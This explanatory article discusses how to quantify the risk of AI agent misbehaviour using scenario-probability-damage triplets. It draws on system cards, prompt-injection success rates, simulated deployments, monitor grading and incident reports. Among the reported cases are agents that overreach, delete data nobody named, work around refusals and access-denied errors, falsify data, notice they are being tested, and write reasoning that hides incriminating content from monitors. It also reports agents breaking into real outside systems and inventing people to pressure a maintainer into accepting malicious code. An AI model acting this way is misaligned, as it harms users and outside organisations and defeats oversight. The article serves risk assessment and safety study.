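# How to quantify the risk of AI agent misbehaviour: likelihood, reachable impact and permissions

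## What does it mean to put a number on an agent's risk?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or a payment service. Putting a number on its risk means estimating how often the agent will do something that its user or operator neither asked for nor allowed, and how much damage it could do with the access it has. Insurers, certifiers, courts and the people who approve a company's new software can all use such a number. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, argue that these institutions need an estimate of the loss, with its evidence and uncertainty, before the agent acts. Approval tends to stall without one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that never leave the experimental stage because risk assessors will not authorise behaviour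 they cannot characterise.

### From a wrong output to a wrong action

On its own, a language model only produces text. The software around it, which engineers call the scaffold or harness, gives it tools, memory and instructions. To use a tool, the model writes a call, which is text in a fixed format that names the tool and gives the details of the request. The scaffold executes the call under the agent's account and returns the result to the model as more text. The model then writes its next call. A run is one attempt at one task, from instruction to stop, and a trajectory is the record of the steps in a run.

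If a chatbot names the wrong folder in an answer, the person reading it may notice the mistake. If an agent puts the same wrong folder in a delete command, the scaffold runs the command and deletes the folder. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives a hypothetical example in which a user wants supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The misreading led to a financial loss only because the assistant could make purchases.

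Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the model, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. The share of usage from tools that change things rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein inferred usage from downloads and could not see whether agents then called the tools, so the shares are approximate, but the upward trend is clear enough. Software development accounted for 90% of the downloads.

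A coding agent is therefore a natural example. Suppose a firm runs one 20,000 times a year, or about 80 times each working day, and fears that it will delete data. Stein cites agents in production use that have already deleted live databases by mistake, and Zhao and colleagues mention a provider that separated its development and production databases only after a coding agent had deleted production data.

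### Error, overreach and prompt injection

Misbehaviour here means an action by the agent outside what its user or operator asked for or allowed. This excludes abuse, in which a user directs the agent to do harm and it complies, and user error, such as when an employee orders the wrong deletion and the agent carries it out. Misbehaviour in this sense can arise in three ways.

An error occurs when an agent pursues the right goal but makes a mistake along the way. For example, the firm's agent sets out to clear a test database, confuses two addresses and clears the live one. The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026) reports a more everyday example from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, in which an agent books a medical appointment on the wrong date.

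An agent overreaches when it understands the situation correctly but goes too far in pursuit of its task. Suppose an agent is told to make a test pass, and the test is failing because the disk is full. The agent empties a directory that nobody mentioned, and the test passes. Nothing in the trajectory looks like confusion, and someone who checks only whether the agent completed its task will count the run as a success.

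In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or a code comment, so that the agent acts for someone other than its user. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* uses the term "rogue actions" for both these unwanted actions and accidental ones that stem from a reasoning error or a hallucination (a statement that the model made up). The emptied directory doesn't clearly fit either category, because it involved neither an attacker nor a mistake of fact.

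The three are worth keeping apart because their likelihoods depend on different things. Errors depend on how hard the tasks are for the model. Overreach needs an obstacle, so it depends on how often the agent meets one. Prompt injection needs an attacker and a channel, and Stein notes that an agent with access to the open web is more likely to meet hostile instructions. If the firm's agent reads only the firm's own code, the chance may be very small. It rises when someone connects the agent to a public forum for bug reports, even though the model hasn't changed. *MATRA* (2026), a method for modelling attacks on agents, makes a similar separation in its calculations. It gives an accidental event a likelihood of occurring without any hostile actor, whereas its estimate for an attack starts by comparing the attacker's capability with the skill the attack requires.

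All three can lead to the same lost database. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for agents, therefore records the cause of a failure separately from its consequence, which makes it possible to compare different routes to the same harm. An estimate for the firm must do the same, and must assign each deletion to only one cause to avoid counting some twice.

### Risk as a combination and risk as a list

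The most familiar definition of risk, which the EU AI Act uses, combines the probability of harm with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*, as the text stood in May 2026). The Act does not say how to combine the two, but most people multiply them.

An older definition from engineering asks for more. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, broke the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet (s, p, x), made up of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x. The risk is the whole set of them:

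R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), … , (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Two scenarios at the invented firm show what information we lose by reducing the set to a product. The figures are also invented, chosen only to make the two products equal.

| Scenario (invented figures) | Times per year | Loss each time | Product per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes a developer's scratch files | 200 | $50 | $10,000 |
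| Agent deletes the customer database | 0.01 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Anything not yet on the list | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The two known scenarios are equally bad by the measure in the last column, but they differ in practice. The scratch files disappear about four times a week, a nuisance the firm can budget for. The database disappears once a century on average, but a small firm might not survive losing it. The firm can detect the scratch-file problem from two weeks of its own records, but those records will probably contain no example of the database loss for decades, because once a century, at 20,000 runs a year, is one run in two million.

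Kaplan and Garrick called "probability times consequence" misleading for this reason and preferred "probability and consequence". They also gave a way to draw the set, which is to order the scenarios by damage and, for each level of damage, add up the frequencies of all scenarios at least that bad. At the firm, losses of $50 or more occur 200.01 times a year, and losses of $1,000,000 or more occur 0.01 times a year. Those two points give more information than the combined product of $20,000, which could describe either frequent small losses or a rare catastrophe.

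Multiplying probability by cost also leaves out any harm that has no price. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) gives the example of a fire with a likelihood of 0.01% that would cost $100,000, cause two injuries and environmental problems, and damage the owner's reputation. Probability times cost is $10, which leaves out the injuries and the other harms without a price.

The product is still useful. Summed over all kinds of failure, it gives the expected loss, which TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* treats as one of several measures an analyst can derive from the set of scenarios. Expected loss is measured in money per year, so a firm can compare it with the yearly cost of a safeguard. Kaplan and Garrick did not object to such a summary as long as its user remembered how much information it leaves out. It is sensible to keep the list of scenarios and calculate the product from it, since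 the individual scenarios can't be recovered afterwards.

The table's last row covers scenarios the analysts did not think of. Critics of a well-known American study of reactor safety objected that a finite list of scenarios cannot cover infinitely many possibilities, so the danger lies in whatever the list leaves out. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a category called "other" and asking what probability it deserves. There is always some evidence for estimating that probability, namely that nothing in the category has happened so far. This row deserves more attention for an agent than it would get for a pump or a valve. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* observes that conventional risk assessment assumes everything a system will do can be listed, and that this assumption fails for an agent with a broad remit. Companies usually respond by restricting what the agent can do until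 a list becomes possible, which also makes the agent less useful.

"How likely" can be answered with a frequency or a probability. Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge. A failure rate is a frequency: the number of failures of a stated kind divided by a stated count of opportunities, which may be runs, single turns of a conversation or attempted attacks. The firm needs a probability, the chance of a stated kind of misbehaviour per run or per year in its own setting. A failure rate doesn't give this directly, so somebody has to argue from one to the other. Since the firm's agent runs thousands of times, a true frequency of deletion exists, but nobody has measured it. For such cases Kaplan recommended spreading probability over the possible frequencies instead of choosing a single value. Where data are scarce, *Adapting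 Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses coarser bands, for instance a factor of ten wide. The firm could reasonably accept "between one run in ten thousand and one in a hundred thousand" as an answer, whereas a figure with three decimal places would be hard to believe.

### The model and the deployment

An agent's risk depends on its tools as well as its model, so calling a model "safe" leaves out part of the risk. According to Stein, the model determines the tendency to misbehave, and the tools determine whether that tendency does any harm. If the same model uses an account that can only read files, it cannot delete the database through that account, whatever command it writes.

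Risk therefore belongs to a deployment, meaning a model together with its scaffold, tools, permissions, tasks, safeguards and users. Permissions are what the agent's accounts and credentials let it read, change, delete, send or spend. A safeguard is a measure outside the model that blocks, delays or reverses an action, such as an approval step or a backup. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that most safety questions have no answer until someone specifies the context. They were writing mainly about misuse, and thought the argument was weaker for accidents and prompt injection. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objected that some interventions do belong at the model level. Both points hold for the firm. A model that seldom writes a stray delete command lowers the risk in every deployment that uses it, but the firm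 cannot learn from testing the model alone what a stray command would destroy. The failure figures that developers publish come from their own set-ups, which have different tools and tasks from the firm's.

Permissions determine the part of an agent's risk that Kaplan and Garrick call the hazard. A hazard is a source of danger, described by a list of scenarios and damages without their probabilities. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk, while crossing it in the Queen Elizabeth is a small one. For an agent, the corresponding quantity is the reachable impact, the loss that a failure could cause given what the agent can actually access and what the firm can restore afterwards.

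Risk also depends on what the observer knows. Kaplan and Garrick recalled a man in Los Angeles who would have called it perfectly safe to put his hand in his mailbox, because he did not know that someone had left a rattlesnake there. A firm can be similarly unaware of what its agent can reach. Its documents may list the agent's declared permissions as one code repository, while the machine the agent runs on holds an old password to the customer database. The agent's effective permissions, meaning what it can do once inherited credentials and misconfigurations are counted, then include the database. The firm's risk estimate will be wrong because it leaves the database out, even before anyone calculates a probability.

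### What the firm does not know

Kaplan advised starting an assessment by writing down the scenario in which everything goes to plan. In the invented firm's plan, a developer describes a fault, and the agent edits a working copy of the code through a shell, runs the tests and submits the change for a colleague to review. No stored data is lost. The feared event is a departure from this plan in which the agent, without being told to, deletes data the firm wanted to keep.

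To put a number on the risk of that event, the firm has to find out how often the agent attempts such a deletion, whether the attempt succeeds, and how much damage a successful attempt does.

An attempt is a delete command that the agent issues outside its instructions, whether or not the command succeeds. The number of runs out of 20,000 with at least one attempt depends on the model, and also on the tasks, the scaffold and the content that the agent reads.

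Whether the command goes through depends on the effective permissions and the safeguards. *MATRA* estimates this step separately, as the probability that an event succeeds despite the existing controls. Zhao and colleagues distinguish a gate that ends the run when a command looks dangerous from one that refuses the command and lets the agent try again. After a refusal, the agent may find another way to carry out the same deletion, so the firm needs to know whether any attempt in the run succeeds, which a count of blocked commands doesn't show.

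The damage depends least on the agent. The same command could delete a table that the firm can restore in an afternoon from last night's backup, or delete the table together with its backups, which may end the business.

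## What do developers' pre-release tests measure?

The invented firm wants to know how often its coding agent will attempt a deletion that nobody asked for. The closest public figures are in system cards, the documents in which developers describe their pre-release tests of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is a useful example because it covers overwritten data, requests for approval, prompt injection and misbehaviour in real coding work. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna.

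OpenAI got some of the card's figures from tasks designed to make the model fail, and others from replaying real conversations using the new model. Failure rates on the designed tasks are often 10% or more, while serious failures occur in far fewer than 1% of replayed conversations. Both rates can be correct for the same model because the designed tasks always create a difficult situation that seldom arises in ordinary work.

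### Tasks designed to make the model fail

The test closest to OpenAI's concern measures whether a coding agent can finish a task without overwriting someone else's work. OpenAI plants changes and data in the agent's working environment, as though the user had put them there, where a careless agent will destroy them. Sol avoided destroying them in 83% of test tasks, compared with 88% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Terra scored 81% and Luna 73%. OpenAI does not report the number of tasks.

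Sol therefore failed 17% of the time when a task contained a trap. Multiplying 17% by the firm's 20,000 runs would give 3,400 overwrites a year, but that estimate is valid only if every run contains a trap.

An agent that never touched a file would score a perfect 1.00 for avoidance. OpenAI therefore adds a combined score, which counts a task only if the agent left the planted data alone and did the job correctly. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44 on this measure. If the avoidance and combined scores come from the same tasks, Sol protected the data but got the job wrong in 39% of them, and GPT-5.5 did so in 44%. GPT-5.5's higher avoidance score would then come entirely from tasks it got wrong.

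The test conditions also changed between models. OpenAI used to test and deploy its models with extra instructions to be careful, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwrites without them. The card does not make clear whether GPT-5.5's 0.88 includes the extra instructions. A firm that writes its own instructions should know which set-up produced the number it relies on.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows how much test results depend on the task. On the standard test, GPT-5.5 avoided destructive actions in 90% of cases. On a harder test, where it had to undo its own changes after a long run while keeping the user's, it preserved the user's work in only 57% of cases. Cleaning up after a long run is an ordinary request for a coding agent, so the lower figure may be more relevant for some firms.

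OpenAI also tests whether the model asks for approval while operating a computer. The model's standing instructions include a confirmation policy that lists the actions needing the user's consent. Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communications and 0.93 for confirmations in general. Each score is again a share of test cases, and OpenAI doesn't state how many there were. A score of 0.98 could mean one miss in 50 or 20 misses in 1,000. GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 for transactions, but rounding alone could hide a failure rate of up to 0.5%.

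Two months later, OpenAI tested Sol again in harder conditions for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The tasks used workplace applications such as email, messaging and sales software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without the confirmation policy and counted how often something went wrong.

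| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the policy in place, Sol made unauthorised transactions 7.4% of the time. The tasks probably explain why this result is so different from the earlier figure of 0.98, since OpenAI designed the later ones to be adversarial. The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but made little difference to Astra's. A firm that builds its own agent on Sol without the policy would therefore be running a considerably riskier agent than the default product.

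The zeros in the last row are encouraging for a firm worried about deletion, but they come from office and browser work. Because the figures are rounded to one decimal place, 0.0% could also mean a failure rate of up to about 1 in 2,000.

### Prompt injection by surface and number of attempts

OpenAI tested resistance to prompt injection by placing known attacks in the results that tools return to the model. The score is the share of attacks the model resisted. Sol scored 1.000 on connectors, which link a model to outside services such as email, and 0.910 on search and function calling, where OpenAI used stronger attacks in much the same format. The cheaper Terra scored slightly higher on search and function calling, at 0.946.

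A perfect score against known attacks is weak evidence about new ones. A model's score can also change after release. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on connectors in its own card and 1.000 in the GPT-5.6 card, where OpenAI notes that comparison values come from recent snapshots of older models. By September, OpenAI had dropped both tests because nearly all recent models scored close to the maximum.

The replacement is GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to discover new attacks by playing repeatedly against a defending model. In an addition to the GPT-5.6 card dated 3 August 2026, OpenAI defines the new rate as successful attacks divided by all queries to the defending model. For attacks that came through third-party content, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so successful attacks fell from about one in 27 queries to about one in 480.

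Real attackers can try more than once. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security, ran 1,810 selected attacks against Astra and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario. OpenAI reports 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Sol's score of 1.000 on connectors also measures resistance to prompt injection, but it counts individual attacks that OpenAI already knew, not scenarios in which any of 15 attempts succeeded.

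Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, breaks its results down further by surface (the kind of environment the agent works in), number of attempts and safeguards. VentureBeat and *AI agent governance* (2026), an article by the software vendor WorkOS, give figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A later VentureBeat article covers the May system card for Opus 4.8.

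| Surface | Model | Attempts | Safeguards | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained coding environment | Opus 4.6 | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Graphical interface | Opus 4.6 | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface | Opus 4.6 | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface | Opus 4.6 | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | Rate per attempt | Off | 31.5% |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | Rate per attempt | On | 0.5% |

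Prompt injection depends on both the surface and the model, although WorkOS concludes that it depends only on the surface. The Opus 4.6 rows show the effect of the surface. The choice of model also matters a great deal on a given surface. VentureBeat reports that on the browser test without safeguards, the success rate per attempt fell from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview. For the invented firm, the zero in the coding environment is good news as long as its agent stays in a similarly constrained environment. If someone gives the agent a browser, the firm needs the browser figures.

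The graphical-interface rows also show why the many-attempt rate has to be measured rather than calculated from the single-attempt rate. If attempts were independent, each with a 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Presumably this attacker succeeds within a few attempts in some scenarios and almost never succeeds in others.

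Safeguards cut the attack success rate in the browser by a factor of about 60, but they cut the 200-attempt success rate on the graphical interface only from 78.6% to 57.1%. These results come from different models and surfaces, so they are only loosely comparable, but a safeguard that stops most single attempts may do much less against someone who keeps trying. Results also depend on the attacker's skill. Anthropic says it tests its browser extension with an internal attacker that tries and combines many techniques already known to work, which is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks.

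Opus 5, which followed in July 2026, did better again. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases for Opus 5 and 20.0% for Sol. OpenAI's own card gives Sol 27.0% after the same number of attempts, but on a different selection of Gray Swan's attacks, so the two Sol figures are not directly comparable. Schneier also holds that prompt injection cannot be prevented in general, although developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

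Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker that puts models from different developers through the same tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the success rate within 15 attacks was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These results are better evidence for choosing between models than figures from separate cards. The cards also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists several later ones, including an update for GPT-6 Luna dated 29 October 2026.

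### Replaying past conversations

None of these tests shows how often a failure will occur in ordinary use. OpenAI tries to forecast that rate with deployment simulation, which the GPT-5.6 card describes as follows.

1. OpenAI draws a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the old model, GPT-5.5, from users who allow it to use their data.
2. It removes the old model's last reply and keeps everything before it.
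3. The new model, Sol, writes a reply of its own.
4. An automated grader labels each new reply for a list of misbehaviours. The number of flagged replies divided by the number of replies is the forecast rate.
5. OpenAI repeats the exercise with GPT-5.5 writing the replies, and compares the two simulated rates.

The last step matters because the simulation has errors too. If it makes some misbehaviour look twice as common as it is, it will probably do so for both models, so the comparison between them will still hold.

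For disallowed content, the tests estimate the rate of violations per conversation turn. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns with Sol would violate its harassment policy. Overall, it expected about as many violations as with GPT-5.5. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and disallowed mental-health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI called a change significant if it had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance, and did not correct for testing many categories. About one in ten unchanged categories could therefore show a significant change by chance, so a single small shift is weak evidence of a real change.

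OpenAI measures the accuracy of a simulated rate by a symmetric multiplicative error. For a simulated rate r₁ and a real rate r₂, it is the larger of the two ratios:

error = max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

The error is the larger of the simulated and real rates divided by the smaller, so rates of 10 and 15 in 100,000 give an error of 1.5x, whichever is the real one. A perfect match gives 1x. In the GPT-5.6 card, the median error for disallowed content was 1.2x. An error of that size would put the real harassment rate between about 7.2 and 10.3 in 100,000. But at least half the categories had errors that large or larger, and the larger errors were concentrated among the rarer behaviours.

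A more serious limitation is that OpenAI obtained the 1.2x figure by simulating GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations and comparing the result with what the model had actually done. This checks how faithfully the simulation reproduces a model already in use, but a forecast for a new model can also go wrong because people start using it differently. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation.

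In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared forecast rates of misbehaviour with the real rates after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four OpenAI releases. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the simulation after that model's release. Among behaviours whose real rate had changed by at least 1.5x, the simulation got the direction of change right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's sets of deliberately difficult prompts.

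The simulation did less well against the simplest alternative, assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. It came closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours and was no better on average. Where the rate had changed by at least 1.5x, it came closer for 8 of 11. The method therefore helps mainly when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a forecast is most useful.

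Its largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents the step as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and later measured 35.2, 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. If the simulation had matched the real environment perfectly, their largest error would have been about 2.5x.

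Developers' pre-release tests can't measure very rare events. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. The invented firm loses its customer database in one run in two million, which is ten times rarer. The loss is rarer still per message, because each run contains many messages.

However, the method largely avoids a problem with designed tests, which is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test than it would in real use. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into real use and tests, it labelled as tests 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the simulated ones and nearly all the traditional tests.

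OpenAI applied the same procedure to what it calls misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT, such as deceiving the user about completed work. It forecast that, compared with GPT-5.5, Sol would misrepresent its work about 30% less often and conceal uncertainty 10% less often. The median error of these forecasts was 1.5x, and several individual errors were too large to be explained by chance.

### Severity levels in coding work

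Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because each step depends on what the previous command did. Letting an unreleased model run commands on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools. The simulating model draws on a copy of the code as it was at the time, the original trajectory, a store of past commands and their results, and read-only connections to outside services.

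To test whether the imitation is convincing, OpenAI shows a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asks which is real. The judge would choose a perfect imitation half the time. Williams and colleagues raised the simulated continuation's share of choices from 11.6% to 49.5% by adding the code copy and the other aids. For Sol, OpenAI reports 42%, so the judge still identified the real continuation somewhat more often than chance.

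Sol and GPT-5.5 each continued the same partly finished tasks, taken from OpenAI employees' own use of coding agents. A monitor model read the trajectory and the agent's written reasoning, then graded the final turn from level 0 to level 4. Low levels cover behaviour such as overstating confidence or claiming success too readily. Level 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include deleting data from cloud storage without asking, disabling a monitoring system and uploading credentials to an unapproved service. Level 4 applies only when the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan, which OpenAI has not seen from Sol.

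This scale grades an action by how the user would feel about it, not by the loss it causes, so an agent that deletes a forgotten test file from cloud storage and one that deletes the customer database could both receive a 3. Level 4 differs from level 3 in the plan behind the action, so an honest mistake could ruin a firm without reaching level 4. In Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, the count of level-3 actions gives some information about the probability p but almost none about the damage x.

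OpenAI found that Sol took level-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. Its monitoring of real use inside the company showed an increase of similar size. In one flagged case, the model deleted three virtual machines that the user had not named. OpenAI suspects that the increase is partly due to Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, and has seen a stronger effect when the instructions stress persistence. The card's text calls the absolute rates "low" but gives no figure for either model.

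The cards before and after it do give numbers. In April, OpenAI gave a level-3 rate of 0.01% for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking. In September, it compared Sol with Astra on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above (0.135%, or about one task in 740), and Astra received 34 (0.063%, or about one in 1,600). Milder misbehaviour was far more common, with level-1 or level-2 flags on 19.46% of Sol's tasks and 13.62% of Astra's.

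Only comparisons within a card, where both models continue the same tasks, are reasonably secure. The figures do not show that serious misbehaviour increased thirteenfold between GPT-5.5 and Sol, because the tasks differed and OpenAI had increased the number of categories that the monitor tracks from 6 to 11. OpenAI also warned in the GPT-5.6 card that severity levels are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

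The denominator is also easy to misread. In the Astra comparison, each of the 54,218 tasks contributes one final turn after a conversation that OpenAI held fixed. A complete run by the firm's agent may contain many turns, and the agent could misbehave in any of them.

The rates also depend on what the monitor catches. OpenAI tested an earlier version of the monitor on 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as level 3, and it graded them at 3 or above 97.6% of the time. It did so 69% of the time on 63 borderline transcripts. OpenAI then removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to simulate an unanticipated failure. The monitor still detected most cases, but graded fewer than half of them at level 3. A count of level-3 flags will therefore tend to miss new kinds of failure.

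### How far the GPT-6 Astra results can be trusted

OpenAI claims that Astra is better aligned than Sol, and the fall from 73 flags to 34 is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. But Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 9.6% of trajectories, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had done this, Astra still received about 57% fewer level-3 flags. Stated awareness of being tested therefore does not explain the improvement, though this check cannot rule out that Astra recognised tests without writing so.

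Some of the fall in flags could also be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The monitor relies partly on the agent's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. This is less of a concern for deletion than for deception, because OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions are usually evident from the commands alone. Flags for credential searches, however, became more common with Astra, which matters to any firm that leaves old passwords on its machines.

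Astra's advantage was larger on tests of whether a model respects restrictions. After an automatic reviewer refused a command, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, and Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning such as an access-denied error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, which is still a lot for a firm worried about overreach. OpenAI ran these tests at the highest reasoning setting and without the released product's safeguards, and the warnings mostly concerned low-stakes situations.

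Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo does not regard the low rates it found as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the testing period was short and Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

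The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra through simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. How often Astra attacked outside software projects depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. It did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

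## What do counts of failures in actual runs show?

The software projects that Astra attacked in AISI's challenges were simulated, but in July 2026 AISI discovered that other agents had targeted real projects on the internet. Several organisations have published counts of agent failures that nobody had planned. These counts could help the invented firm because they come from agents with working tools and real access, but the rates calculated from them range from about one run in 12 to about one transcript in 120 million. Much of that range comes from differences in which runs people searched and what they counted.

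### Ten runs out of 122 at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one challenge, using seven models, from a comparison of two cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks). To see the most the models could do, AISI left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, and AISI catalogued 19 such actions. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people who pressed the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

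Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, but the models differed greatly. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, spread over nine runs. OpenAI's Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

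If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the headline figure might have been 21%. The five other models had about nine runs each, and finding zero failures in so few runs does not rule out a substantial failure rate.

Earlier runs also influenced later ones. According to AISI, the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. An agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with directions to accounts and material it had set up, and agents in later runs found and used them. One failure therefore made others easier, and AISI might have counted fewer failures if agents had been unable to find what earlier ones left behind.

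The task itself made overreach more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond its intended scope to solve the challenge. But agents also overreached in runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake explains only part of the behaviour. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone because it had not thought this necessary. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against reading the figures as a failure rate for commercial products, which normally run with their safeguards on.

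### Three incidents in 141,006 runs at Anthropic

Anthropic had published a much larger search a few days earlier. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

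Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. But the incidents involved six runs, because Anthropic counts four separate runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same organisation as one incident. The other two incidents were one run each. About one run in 23,500 was therefore part of an incident.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and brought the total to seven runs. The rate should not be updated to four in 141,006, because the fourth incident was in transcripts that the first search had left out. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

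Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, some 2,500 times lower than the July figure. The rate fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts to the denominator, not because Claude had become 2,500 times safer. Presumably few of the added transcripts gave Claude any chance to break into a real company.

Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since Claude appeared to believe it was in a simulation. It later re-ran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 carried on even when the signs of a real target were clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that Claude interpreted the evidence selectively in favour of continuing and was reckless in pursuit of the task, so anyone who had classified the July incidents as misconfiguration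 would have had to reconsider.

The re-runs also cast doubt on the most encouraging result, in which an internal research model stopped its attack after realising that the target was real. When Anthropic restarted that model from different points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most cases. The model may have stopped in the original run only by chance, which the July count could not have shown because it included only one run of that incident.

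### Comparing 8.2% with one in 47,000

AISI's 8.2% counts runs and Anthropic's one in 47,000 counts incidents, so a fair comparison has to use the same unit for both organisations. AISI regards all ten of its runs as part of one incident.

| Unit | AISI | Anthropic, July 2026 | AISI's rate divided by Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's runs, Anthropic's incidents | 10 in 122 | 3 in 141,006 | about 3,900 |
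| Runs for both | 10 in 122 | 6 in 141,006 | about 1,900 |
| Incidents for both | 1 in 122 | 3 in 141,006 | about 390 |

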